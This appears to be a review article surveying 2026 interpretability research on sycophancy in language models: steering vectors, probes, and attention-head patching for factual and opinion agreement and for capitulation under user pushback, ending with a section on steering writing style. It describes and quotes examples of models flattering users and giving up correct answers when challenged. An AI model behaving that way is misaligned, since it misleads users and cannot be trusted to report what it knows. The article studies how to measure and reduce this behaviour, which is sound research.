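Sycophantic agreement may contain several behaviours. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares agreement on facts with agreement on opinions. Sycophancy in both cases means abandoning an earlier position, not just agreeing with a claim in the first message. In the factual conversations, the assistant corrects a false claim, the user objects, and a sycophantic reply then accepts the claim. In the opinion conversations, the assistant starts neutral, then adopts the user's view.

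They built a steering vector for each kind and tested it on both. The table gives the range over which each vector could move the sycophancy rate, in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophancy measured | Vector from the same kind | Vector from the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 68 | 64 |
| | Opinion | 80 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 22 | 11 |
| | Opinion | 59 | 19 |

Whether factual and opinion sycophancy share a representation depends on the model. In Gemma, the vectors for the two were nearly interchangeable, with a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11, and each kind of sycophancy responded much more to its own vector than to the other.

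The steering results are better evidence for this than the cosine similarities. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) compared two difference-in-means directions and found a cosine similarity of 0.785, but got values between 0.6 and 0.9 after shuffling the labels. A high cosine similarity can come from the general shape of a model's activations, so it needs a control like this one.

Probes trained on activations from Baez and colleagues' study also separated sycophantic replies from others very well, but for Gemma, a simple classifier that used only the replies' words did almost as well. The probes could therefore be partly detecting stock phrases such as "You are absolutely right".

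Separate vectors had a modest practical benefit in Llama. With one combined vector, Baez and colleagues could at best reduce sycophancy to 11 per cent for facts and 14 per cent for opinions without spoiling too many replies. With two vectors, they reduced it to 9 and 7 per cent. Part of the gain may come from having two coefficients to tune instead of one. Baez and colleagues didn't test whether the steered model still agreed with users who were right.

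Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by motive instead of subject. They used system prompts to give Gemma 2 9B personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, in 948 situations. (These motives are labels for ways of writing, and the researchers don't claim that the model has them.) For each situation, they subtracted the activation under a neutral prompt from the activation under the persona prompt, which left the change due to the persona.

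A linear probe distinguished the three modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards, while an LLM judge that read only the replies was right 57.8 per cent of the time. Perfect separation isn't surprising, because each mode had its own system prompt. But a probe still reached 96.7 per cent when the researchers dropped the personas and used only the situation to produce each mode, although the wording of the situations could account for some of that.

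The modes of sycophancy shared one dominant direction and differed in smaller components. This would explain why a single sycophancy vector can affect several kinds of sycophancy without distinguishing between them. Adding eight directions for the approval-seeking mode to a neutral run reproduced 98 per cent of the shift in behaviour. The figure was 86 per cent for warmth and 40 per cent for conflict avoidance.

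Removing a mode's directions, however, had less than 7 per cent of the effect of blanking the whole layer. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents the modes redundantly. But they removed the directions at only one layer and only at the last token, so other positions and later layers could have restored the information. Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem by ablating their refusal direction at every layer and token position. Jain and colleagues also didn't try to steer the model from one mode to another, so their results don't show that steering can control the modes separately.

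### Asking about both sides

A test of specificity has to include users who are right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) did this by presenting Llama 3 8B with both sides of 25 topics, ranging from pets to vaccines, in separate conversations. Each prompt described a casual conversation between friends, stated an opinion, and asked the model to answer yes or no and then explain.

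In one example, the model is told 20 times that cats are better pets than dogs, and it agrees every time. In separate conversations, it is told that dogs are better, and it agrees 95 per cent of the time. The two opinions contradict each other, so its agreement must depend mainly on what the user said. Buchan calls a topic sycophantic if the model agrees with each side more than 60 per cent of the time. As a continuous measure, he uses the lower of the two rates, which is 95 per cent here.

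| First opinion / opposite opinion | Agreement with the first (per cent) | Agreement with the opposite (per cent) | Lower rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are better pets / dogs are better pets | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Books are better than films / films are better than books | 90 | 16 | 16 |
| The Earth is flat / the Earth is round | 0 | 100 | 0 |

On a test with only questions about books, a stable preference would look like sycophancy. A test with only the claim that the Earth is flat couldn't detect damage from steering, because agreement is already zero and can't fall. The damage would show up only in answers to users who say the Earth is round.

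Buchan computed a steering vector from some of the topics, using both sides of each. He took the model's average activation before it disagreed, subtracted the average before it agreed, and added the result at layer 8 with a coefficient of 2. Agreement with true statements would stay the same if the vector acted only on sycophancy, but should fall along with sycophantic agreement if the vector caused disagreement in general.

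Agreement on sycophantic topics started at 93.2 per cent and dropped by 89 per cent, while agreement with true statements started at 95.7 per cent and dropped by 14 per cent. The 95.7 per cent baseline matches the average for five of the six factual topics, excluding one on dinosaurs where the model agreed with the truth only 55 per cent of the time. Buchan gives the drop across all six factual topics as 20 per cent.

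The lower of the two agreement rates predicted how much steering would reduce agreement on a topic, with a correlation of 0.88, and 0.84 on 12 new topics. The ethics of zoos was one exception. The model agreed with both sides most of the time, which predicted a fall of 72 per cent, but steering reduced agreement by only 24 per cent.

#### What the difference in effect means

Buchan argues that the similar baselines rule out a uniform push towards disagreement. This is less certain than it looks, because percentages near 100 can hide large differences in how firmly a model gives an answer. Suppose the vector lowers the log-odds of agreeing by 5 for every statement:

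| Log-odds without steering | Agreement without steering (per cent) | Log-odds with steering | Agreement with steering (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95 | −2 | 12 |
| 7 | 99.9 | 2 | 88 |

Twenty trials can barely distinguish an agreement rate of 95 per cent from one of 99.9 per cent, yet the same push nearly eliminates agreement that starts at the lower rate and hardly affects agreement that starts at the higher one. These numbers are invented, but they are close to Buchan's result. He acknowledges a related possibility, that his measure reflects how shallow the model's agreement is. Measuring the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly would test this.

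Buchan also compared the model's activations during sycophantic and factual agreement. For each kind, he found the ten directions along which the activations varied most, then measured how much the two sets of directions overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.15, compared with 0.32 when he divided the same activations at random. But 31 per cent of the steering vector's squared length lay within the sycophantic set and 33 per cent within the factual one. He concludes that a researcher can tell the two kinds of agreement apart from the activations but can't use this vector to target only one of them.

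The evidence that the model distinguishes two kinds of agreement is weaker than the evidence about the vector. All the sycophantic trials were about subjects such as pets, tea and the seasons, while the factual ones were about subjects such as vaccines and evolution. Unlike a random division, Buchan's division separates these subjects, so subject matter alone could reduce the overlap.

#### A vector that does more harm in other prompts

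The model's sycophancy depended heavily on the casual prompt. When Buchan removed the friendly framing, agreement on three sycophantic topics fell from 93 to 5 per cent without any steering. That left little sycophancy for steering to remove, but adding the vector at half the earlier strength still lowered agreement with true statements from 100 to 70 per cent. With the casual prompt, the same strength lowered it only to 97 per cent. A developer who left the vector on for every conversation could therefore lose the most honest agreement in conversations that had little sycophancy to correct.

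These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, which Buchan ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. He also tried the method on Mistral 7B, but steering lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96 to 85 per cent, which was too little for a useful test of specificity. The yes-or-no format is another limitation, because "yes" always meant agreement and "no" disagreement, so the vector might partly encode the choice of word. Questions such as "Am I wrong?", where "no" means agreement, would help to separate agreement from word choice.

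### How the vectors could differ

Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer sycophantic agreement with little effect on genuine agreement, while Buchan couldn't. But their vectors came from different comparisons. Vennemeyer and colleagues made a separate vector for each kind of agreement. Buchan compared all agreement with all disagreement, so his vector should mostly reflect what the two kinds have in common.

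An invented model with two numbers in each activation makes the consequence easier to see. Suppose the first number is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and −1 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false:

| Behaviour | Activation |
|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | (1, 1) |
| Sycophantic agreement | (1, −1) |
| Correct disagreement | (−1, 1) |
| Incorrect disagreement | (−1, −1) |

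Subtract the average of the other three rows from each kind of agreement, and the vectors are:

$$v_{\text{genuine}} = \left(\tfrac{4}{3}, \tfrac{4}{3}\right), \qquad v_{\text{sycophantic}} = \left(\tfrac{4}{3}, -\tfrac{4}{3}\right)$$

The two vectors are perpendicular, much like the directions Vennemeyer and colleagues found in the middle layers. If an early layer contained only the first number, the vectors would be identical, as the directions they found in early layers nearly were. Buchan's comparison of all agreement with all disagreement gives $(2, 0)$ up to its sign. This has the same cosine similarity, 0.71, with both vectors, so it can't favour one kind of agreement over the other.

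The example also suggests why adding the sycophantic vector had so little effect on genuine agreement. The vector pushes the model towards agreeing and towards saying something false. Both pushes lead to the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other and may cancel when the user is right. A combination of general agreement and falsehood could therefore produce selective steering without a special mechanism for sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

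Timing probably matters too. Buchan recorded activations before the reply, when there was no answer yet to be true or false, while Vennemeyer and colleagues recorded them after the reply. In a check on Llama 3.3 70B, their directions separated the behaviours almost perfectly at the end of the answer, but on factual claims they did only slightly better than chance two tokens earlier. Buchan also steered at layer 8, where the two kinds of agreement may not yet have separated.

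The subject matter also differs, since Vennemeyer and colleagues used questions with correct answers, while six of Buchan's seven sycophantic topics were matters of taste. A vector that depends on the difference between true and false has no such difference to use when the question is whether cats are better than dogs. Running both vectors through the dual-stance test on the same model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the extraction method and how much from the topics.

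Even a cleaner comparison may not be enough to separate sycophancy from honest agreement. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) computed separate vectors for giving in to unsupported pressure and for accepting good evidence. The vectors pointed in similar directions, and making them perpendicular improved selectivity only modestly, and not in every model.

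### Borrowing a sceptic's vector

Another approach is to steer the model towards a character who wouldn't flatter the user. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Alam and colleagues (2026) used existing vectors for roles such as a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. Each vector is the difference between the model's activations in that role and in its default role, and none comes from examples of sycophancy. For comparison, the researchers also built a vector that targets sycophancy directly, using contrastive activation addition on about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

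They tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on questions from a survey of philosophers, where the user describes their own view and the model picks one of two answers. Each question appeared in both answer orders. The table gives the change in the log-odds of the sycophantic answer, followed by the change in how often the model chose it, in percentage points:

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
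| Targeted | −0.88 / −8.9 | −1.97 / −20.9 |
| Sceptic | −0.71 / −9.6 | −1.82 / −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 / −8.7 | −2.27 / −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 / −9.3 | −1.70 / −4.4 |
| Ten random vectors, average | −0.15 / +3.0 | −0.76 / −1.6 |

On average, the three role vectors lowered the log-odds 68 per cent as much as the targeted vector in Gemma and 98 per cent as much in Qwen. The Gemma result is more convincing despite the lower percentage. In Qwen, random vectors of the same strength produced more than a third of the role vectors' average effect, and individual random vectors varied widely. The judge vector also lowered Qwen's log-odds almost as much as the sceptic vector did, but changed far fewer of its answers.

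The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the targeted vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. Several directions can therefore reduce sycophancy, as several can induce refusal. But a role's name doesn't reliably predict its effect. Steering towards a scientist or a contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, while Qwen became less sycophantic only when steered away from them. The researchers left both roles out of the averages. Steering towards agreeable roles, such as a peacekeeper, didn't reliably make either model more sycophantic.

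Kelkar and colleagues tested whether steering made Qwen disagree indiscriminately, using 16 simple claims, half of them true, such as "2+2=4", and half false. Qwen answered all 16 correctly without steering and with the sceptic, judge and targeted vectors. With the devil's advocate vector, it was clearly correct on 13, and its other three replies were unclear. These counts come from a regrading, because an earlier keyword search had missed correct answers, including an explicit agreement that 2+2=4. The search had counted 14 correct answers with the judge vector and only 9 with the targeted vector, which made role vectors wrongly appear safer for users who are right.

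Sixteen easy claims are too few to detect a moderate loss of honest agreement, and the regrading relied on a single AI reviewer that could see which vector had produced each reply. The main benchmark can't measure this loss either. Its philosophical questions have no agreed answers, so a fall in agreement could mean less deference or more disagreement with everyone. The role vectors are a low-effort alternative to a targeted vector, but there is no good evidence yet that they are more specific.

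### Learning from degrees of sycophancy

Comparing one sycophantic reply with one neutral reply can pick up any other difference between them. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, tried to filter out these differences by using seven levels of sycophancy. They had a model write a neutral reply, then rewrite it three times, more sycophantically each time. They also produced three increasingly unsycophantic versions.

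They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into 65,536 features. For the sycophantic side, they kept a feature $j$ only if its average value $\bar{a}_j$ never fell from one level to the next:

$$\bar{a}_j^{(0)} \le \bar{a}_j^{(+1)} \le \bar{a}_j^{(+2)} \le \bar{a}_j^{(+3)}$$

A feature with averages of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3 would pass, but one with averages of 0.1, 1.2, 0.3 and 1.4 would fail, even though its first and last levels differ more and it would look better in an ordinary contrast.

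The levels weren't evenly spaced in practice. On a sycophancy scale from −10 to 10, an LLM judge rated the supposedly neutral replies 6.0 on average, and those at the three higher levels 9.7, 9.9 and 9.5. The filter therefore relied partly on differences between replies that all scored near the maximum.

To steer the model, Bohacek and colleagues either set the selected features to zero or pushed them in the opposite direction. They scored replies to 50 opinion questions for three signs of sycophancy: validating the user, being indirect, and accepting the user's framing. The score is the share of these signs that an LLM judge found, so lower is better:

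| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Graded features, all levels, set to zero | 0.33 |
| Best system prompt | 0.33 |
| Persona vector for sycophancy | 0.43 |
| Features from an ordinary contrast | 0.45 to 0.47 |

Graded features did better than the other steering methods but no better than a prompt. Their score of 0.33 was the best from ten versions of the method, and the worst was 0.48. Individual scores had spreads of 0.16 to 0.30 around the averages, so differences of 0.1 are quite uncertain with only 50 questions.

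None of the three signs depends on whether the user is right. In the example that Bohacek and colleagues present as a success, the user asks whether offensive speech is (A) a major problem or (B) not a problem, and the steered model chooses "C", which wasn't an option. The reply agrees less with the user but doesn't answer the question. The dual-stance test would show whether the graded features also reduce agreement with true statements, but Bohacek and colleagues' evaluation included no such comparison.

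## Giving way to pushback: attention heads compared with the residual stream

Capitulation is the form of sycophancy in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The objection can be as slight as "Are you sure?", with no evidence or alternative answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answers that Tyrannosaurus rex lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus. When the user expresses doubt, the model apologises and gives the opposite answer.

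Attention heads carry the user's objection to the position where the second reply begins, so they are an obvious place to intervene. Most of the vectors described so far were added to the residual stream instead. Experiments have produced conflicting results on which place works better.

### Counting capitulations

Genadi and colleagues define the rate of capitulation as:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{first answer correct, second answer incorrect}}{\text{first answer correct}}$$

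The denominator includes only questions the model first answered correctly, because only those answers can go from correct to incorrect. On TruthfulQA, 31 per cent of Gemma 3 4B's answers stayed correct after a challenge and 21 per cent went from correct to incorrect, so the rate is about 21/52, or 40 per cent. The rate excludes the 11 per cent that went from incorrect to correct.

Grading the second answer with a simple search for the correct string undercounts capitulation, because a model often mentions the answer it is giving up. If the correct answer is Mars, the reply "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" would pass. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, instead had an LLM judge grade each reply's final answer. This raised measured capitulation by about 18 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 24 in Llama 3.2 1B.

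Qwen switched to a wrong answer in 41.8 per cent of cases and Llama in 43.1 per cent. Replies that withdrew an answer without giving another were counted separately, and made up a further 1.4 per cent of cases for Qwen and 8.2 per cent for Llama.

The judge makes mistakes too. In their follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), it agreed with one author on 81 per cent of 200 replies, and its most common error was marking a correct answer as incorrect. So the judge probably overcounts capitulation somewhat, whereas string matching undercounts it.

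The length of the reply matters as well. Lee challenged Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions and limited its reply to either 96 or 1,024 tokens. With short replies, the model abandoned 8.4 per cent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong ones. With long replies, the figures were 13.6 and 43.2 per cent. If $a$ is the share of first answers that are correct, $k$ the capitulation rate and $c$ the correction rate, the challenge changes accuracy by:

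$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

With $a$ at 66 per cent, accuracy rises by 5.7 points with long replies ($0.34 \times 43.2 - 0.66 \times 13.6$) and falls by 1.3 points with short ones. Longer replies made the model capitulate more but also made it more accurate. Measuring only capitulation would make this look like a deterioration.

### Steering selected heads

Genadi and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B were giving way to pushback or standing firm. In Gemma, probes on the residual stream reached 99.6 per cent accuracy at layer 15, and probes on MLP outputs reached 97.3 per cent around layer 10. When they probed each attention head separately, only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave highly accurate probes.

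They then steered along the probes' directions, much as Li and colleagues had done for truthfulness, choosing the number of heads and the strength by trying a range of both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each model abandoned:

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Probe directions in selected heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
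| Random directions in heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe directions in MLP outputs | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe directions in the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The Llama result is strong. Steering the selected heads halved the original capitulation rate, while random directions in the heads lowered it to 42.7 per cent. Steering with the residual-stream and MLP probes did no better than the random directions. The Gemma result is much weaker and could easily be due to chance. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would mean that capitulations fell from 35 out of 86 to 31 out of 90.

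The same figures imply that steering the heads didn't simply make the models less likely to change their answers. Gemma corrected about 19 of its 78 wrong answers without steering and 29 of 74 with it, while Llama corrected 20 of 79 without steering and 18 of 80 with it. On two other benchmarks, steering the heads lowered capitulation by 1 to 8 points.

Genadi and colleagues compared what two groups of heads in Gemma attended to during the second reply: the 32 with the most accurate probes and the 32 with the least accurate. The first group attended mostly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology, while the second spread its attention over the whole conversation. This fits the idea that the first group carries the user's doubt into the new answer. But attending to an apology would also make it easy for a probe to detect from a head's output that the model has given in, whether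 or not that head caused it to.

### A direction that disappeared under cross-validation

Aamir and Bin Adil looked for capitulation in the residual stream just before the second reply, when the model had not yet written any apology to detect. They asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions and challenged each answer in four separate conversations, by expressing doubt, claiming expertise, sounding upset or citing other people's opinions. On some questions, the model switched to a wrong answer under one challenge and held firm under another. For each of these questions, they subtracted the average activation when the model held firm from the average when it switched, then averaged the differences over questions.

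They scored each direction by its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen capitulation lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. For example, if two capitulations have projections of 3 and 1, and two cases of holding firm have projections of 2 and 0, the capitulation is higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

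In a pilot with Qwen, 26 capitulations and 26 cases of holding firm gave an AUROC of 0.81. That looks like a real direction, but a difference in means can score this well on data that contains no pattern at all. Suppose each activation is $d$ independent random numbers with a variance of 1, and there are $n$ examples in each group. The average of a group contains $1/n$ of every example in it. When a researcher projects an example onto the difference between the averages, the example is partly being compared with itself, which pushes its score towards its own group by about $d/n$ (before dividing by the vector's length). The two groups end up $2d/n$ apart, with a random spread of about $\sqrt{2d/n}$, so the discriminability index is:

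$$d' \approx \frac{2d/n}{\sqrt{2d/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}}$$

With Qwen's 1,536 numbers and 26 examples per group, this is about 11, which is enough to separate pure noise almost perfectly. The numbers in real activations are correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but 0.81 is still unremarkable.

An example that played no part in building the direction has no such advantage. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore left out one question at a time, built the direction from the rest, and scored the question they had left out. They had to leave out whole questions because conversations about the same question share most of their text. The pilot's AUROC fell to 0.53. The full data, with 48 usable questions for Qwen and 40 for Llama, gave these results:

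| AUROC | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on the data used to build the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Cross-validated by question | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Control direction, cross-validated | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The researchers set the threshold by shuffling the outcomes within each question 20 times, repeating the whole procedure each time, and taking the mean of the results plus two standard deviations. Qwen's direction barely exceeded this threshold, and Llama's did not. Both fell well short of 0.70, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a usable direction, so they didn't attempt any steering. They also didn't test larger models.

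The control direction distinguished prompts with pushback from prompts without it with a perfect score. This rules out a broken procedure, but the test is easy because pushback makes the prompt longer and adds a turn, so the score doesn't show that the procedure would find a subtle direction if there were one.

### The same test in larger models

Two months later, Aamir and Bin Adil's follow-up extended the test to eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. None below 7 billion reached 0.70, but all three larger ones did. The researchers then ablated the direction at every layer in two of these and, for comparison, in the small Qwen model whose direction had failed:

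| Model | Cross-validated AUROC | Correct answers switched to wrong ones (per cent) | Change with ablation, in points (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0 | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2 | +1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |

In Qwen 7B, ablation prevented about a quarter of capitulations. Aamir and Bin Adil argue that the AUROC predicts whether a direction has a causal effect. Three models are weak evidence for this, and the interval for the smallest model includes the effect found in Qwen 7B.

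The direction may also partly represent the wording of the challenge. Each question was paired with each kind of challenge only once, so when the model gave way on a question in one case and held firm in another, the challenges were always of different kinds. In the first layer of Qwen 7B, 57 per cent of heads appeared to predict capitulation, although heads that early can reflect little beyond the words in the prompt. Directions computed within each kind of challenge pointed broadly the same way as the main one, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

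The follow-up also tested every attention head and found no sign that they held a signal missing from the residual stream. In Llama 3.2 3B, where Genadi and colleagues had most success, the best head had an AUROC of 0.650, just below the 0.655 needed to rule out luck when searching 672 heads. This doesn't contradict the steering result, since Aamir and Bin Adil didn't steer any heads. They also recorded activations before the second reply, whereas Genadi and colleagues' labelled examples included it. The heads might show little sign of capitulation until the model starts writing that reply.

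### Heads that carry a stated opinion

Probes can't show which heads cause a change of answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested for these causes in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* using activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. They used science questions that Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B answered correctly when given only the question but got wrong when the user added an opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)".

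Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the user's answer. Chen and colleagues copied activations at the last token from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how much of the original preference this restored:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

If $\Delta$ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or half.

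For comparison, they also swapped the letters of two options without adding an opinion, so that the correct answer had a new letter. In Llama, patching the residual stream changed the answer to this prompt only from layer 17 of 32, where the model retrieves its answer. With an opinion in the prompt, patching had an effect from about layer 12. Information about the opinion therefore reaches the last position several layers before the model retrieves its answer.

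A few early attention heads carry the opinion there. The researchers kept only questions where the model agreed with the wrong opinion, so agreement started at 100 per cent. Patching four of these heads in Llama reduced it to 13.5 per cent. In Mistral and Gemma, more heads carry the opinion, and patching ten reduced agreement to 18.6 and 23.0 per cent respectively.

Patching needs a second run without the opinion, so it identifies a cause but isn't a practical remedy. Setting a head's output to zero is simpler. Zeroing a single head in Llama raised accuracy despite a wrong opinion by up to 44 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on the plain questions by no more than 6 points. In the other two models, the largest gain was 16 to 18 points.

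Eight of Llama's ten most influential early heads were the same as before in each of three variations: when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, when the questions had no answer options, and when the user proposed the wrong answer only after the model had replied. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four were the same. Several of the other heads carried the model's original correct answer, and patching them helped to restore it. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the original answer. This would explain how the model can give way when the user offers no alternative, but they infer the suppression from what probes could read in the heads and the effect of patching them.

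The difference also shows up in behaviour. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged eleven frontier models and found that a model's ranking under challenges that assert the opposite answer barely predicted its ranking under challenges that only express doubt.

### Where to intervene

Results from Genadi and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues both favour intervening on the attention heads that bring the user's words to the point where the model answers. Aamir and Bin Adil's first study gives a reason why a single residual-stream vector might fail in small models. Together, these studies make a good case for trying heads first, but they don't identify one set of heads that would work for every kind of pressure.

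Other tests of heads have had mixed results. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found a small group of heads that makes models follow hints in multiple-choice questions. Patching these heads also reversed 75 per cent of the cases in which Gemma 2 2B gave way to a challenge, but only 44 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, and the heads played a modest role in free-form answers. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied Genadi and colleagues' method to five other models, using claims that named a wrong answer. Its score was the rate at which a model accepted supplied evidence minus the rate at which it followed unsupported claims. Steering the heads brought little or no benefit, changing this score by between −4.1 and +2.3 points. The paper promotes a rival method, but its result is what one would expect if doubt and stated opinions depend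 on different heads.

Steering the residual stream can also work. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that a difference in means taken from capitulating replies steers capitulation, and works best when the replies include an explicit apology or disagreement. Lee added a vector at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, which reduced capitulation from 6.1 per cent to zero when the model had to answer without reasoning first. However, the same vector cut the correction of wrong answers from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, so accuracy did not change. In two other models, Lee's vectors had little effect or did no better than random ones.

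Intervening on attention doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. When Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma 2 2B's attention to the user's suggestion to a tenth of its normal level, they removed 75 per cent of the harm done by wrong suggestions and 76 per cent of the benefit of right ones. Genadi and colleagues' steering seems to have preserved corrections, but the test was small and covered only two small models.

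The other gap is that Genadi and colleagues compared heads with the residual stream only in models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, below the size at which Aamir and Bin Adil began to find a usable residual-stream direction. The heads' advantage could therefore be specific to small models. Repeating the comparison in Qwen 2.5 7B, using the same challenges and counting corrections as well as capitulations, would test this.

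## Steering writing style

Sycophancy can appear in a single sentence, but a writing style has to last for the whole reply. Researchers have steered many styles by adding a vector to the model's activations at every token, and readers notice the difference. However, style vectors often change the content of the text too, and asking for the style in the prompt is a strong alternative.

### Averaging over texts in a style

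Konen and colleagues computed their style vectors for Alpaca 7B, an early open-weight chat model. They ran texts in one style through the model, averaged the activations at each layer, and subtracted the average for all the other styles in the dataset. This difference in means doesn't require paired texts. Six emotions need only six vectors, rather than the 30 needed to have a separate vector from each emotion to every other.

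For comparison, Konen and colleagues adapted an older method that trains a vector for each example sentence. They gave the model an empty prompt, added a random vector, and adjusted the vector until the model produced the sentence. They then averaged the trained vectors in the same way as the activations. Training took 100 to 150 hours per dataset, even with sentences of at most 50 characters, while recording activations took no more than 8 hours.

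The vectors from activations also steered better than the trained ones, partly because they drew on far more text. Training produced usable vectors for only 89 emotional sentences. When limited to the same 89, the activation method also steered emotions poorly, and replies drifted towards joy.

The researchers tested the vectors on 50 factual prompts and 49 that left room for opinion or feeling. Automatic classifiers detected clear shifts in sentiment and emotion in responses to the more open prompts, and positive sentiment was easier to induce than negative. Factual answers hardly changed, since a question like "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" leaves little room for joy or anger. The evidence for Shakespearean style is weaker because the researchers gave sample outputs but no scores.

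The sentiment vector came from restaurant reviews, so it also encoded some of their subject matter. When asked about a typical family's day in 1980 and steered towards positive sentiment, the model described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner. Averaging over many texts removes random differences between them, but not a topic that most of them share.

### What readers noticed

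Automatic classifiers may respond to changes that people don't notice, so Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people for *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a Llama 3 model towards six emotions by adding a vector at every layer, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each participant read the replies to one of 19 prompts and rated each reply's emotions and comprehensibility from 0 to 7.

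Readers perceived more of the intended emotion for every target except surprise. The table gives average ratings for three of the emotions, with the intended emotion first and comprehensibility second:

| Steering strength | Anger | Disgust | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 / 5.91 | 0.75 / 5.83 | 0.85 / 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 / 5.66 | 1.98 / 5.70 | 2.17 / 5.69 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 / 5.16 | 4.54 / 4.66 | 4.03 / 5.22 |
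| 0.35 | 3.10 / 4.10 | 4.86 / 2.77 | 4.80 / 4.11 |

Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, because comprehensibility began to fall beyond it. But at 0.15, these three emotions had risen only about a third as much as they eventually would, so making a text noticeably fearful means losing some clarity. Joy was easier to steer. It rose from 2.57 to 3.81 at 0.15, and comprehensibility fell only slightly even at the highest strength.

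The paper's abstract gives a correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings of quality, but the body of the paper gives that figure for ratings of emotion. It is an average over six emotions, whose correlations range from 0.157 for surprise to 0.985 for disgust. Each correlation is calculated from just eight points, one per steering strength, so any two measures that rise steadily will correlate strongly. But human and model ratings of comprehensibility did begin to fall at about the same strength.

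The classifier's scores mostly did not reflect the mix of emotions that readers perceived. When the researchers steered towards fear, readers' ratings of sadness rose from 1.18 without steering to 2.28 at a strength of 0.3, while the classifier's scores for emotions other than the target mostly stayed flat or fell. Anger was an exception, as readers noticed more disgust in the angry texts and the classifier's disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5, while its anger score reached only about 0.2. Individual readers disagreed considerably, but averages over ten readers were fairly consistent for every emotion except surprise.

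Diallo and colleagues define style as how something is said, with the facts unchanged, but in their own examples steering changes the facts too. Without steering, the model described a 1980s family with neon clothes, spaghetti and board games. When steered towards anger, it made the text angrier by inventing a hardship: the children had to wear the same clothes every day because their parents couldn't afford new ones.

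### Thirty-six traits

Emotions are only a small part of style. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 stylistic traits, from bullet points to archaic language, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built a steering vector for each trait with a method developed for personality traits. The model answers the same questions under instructions either to show the trait or to avoid it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of replies.

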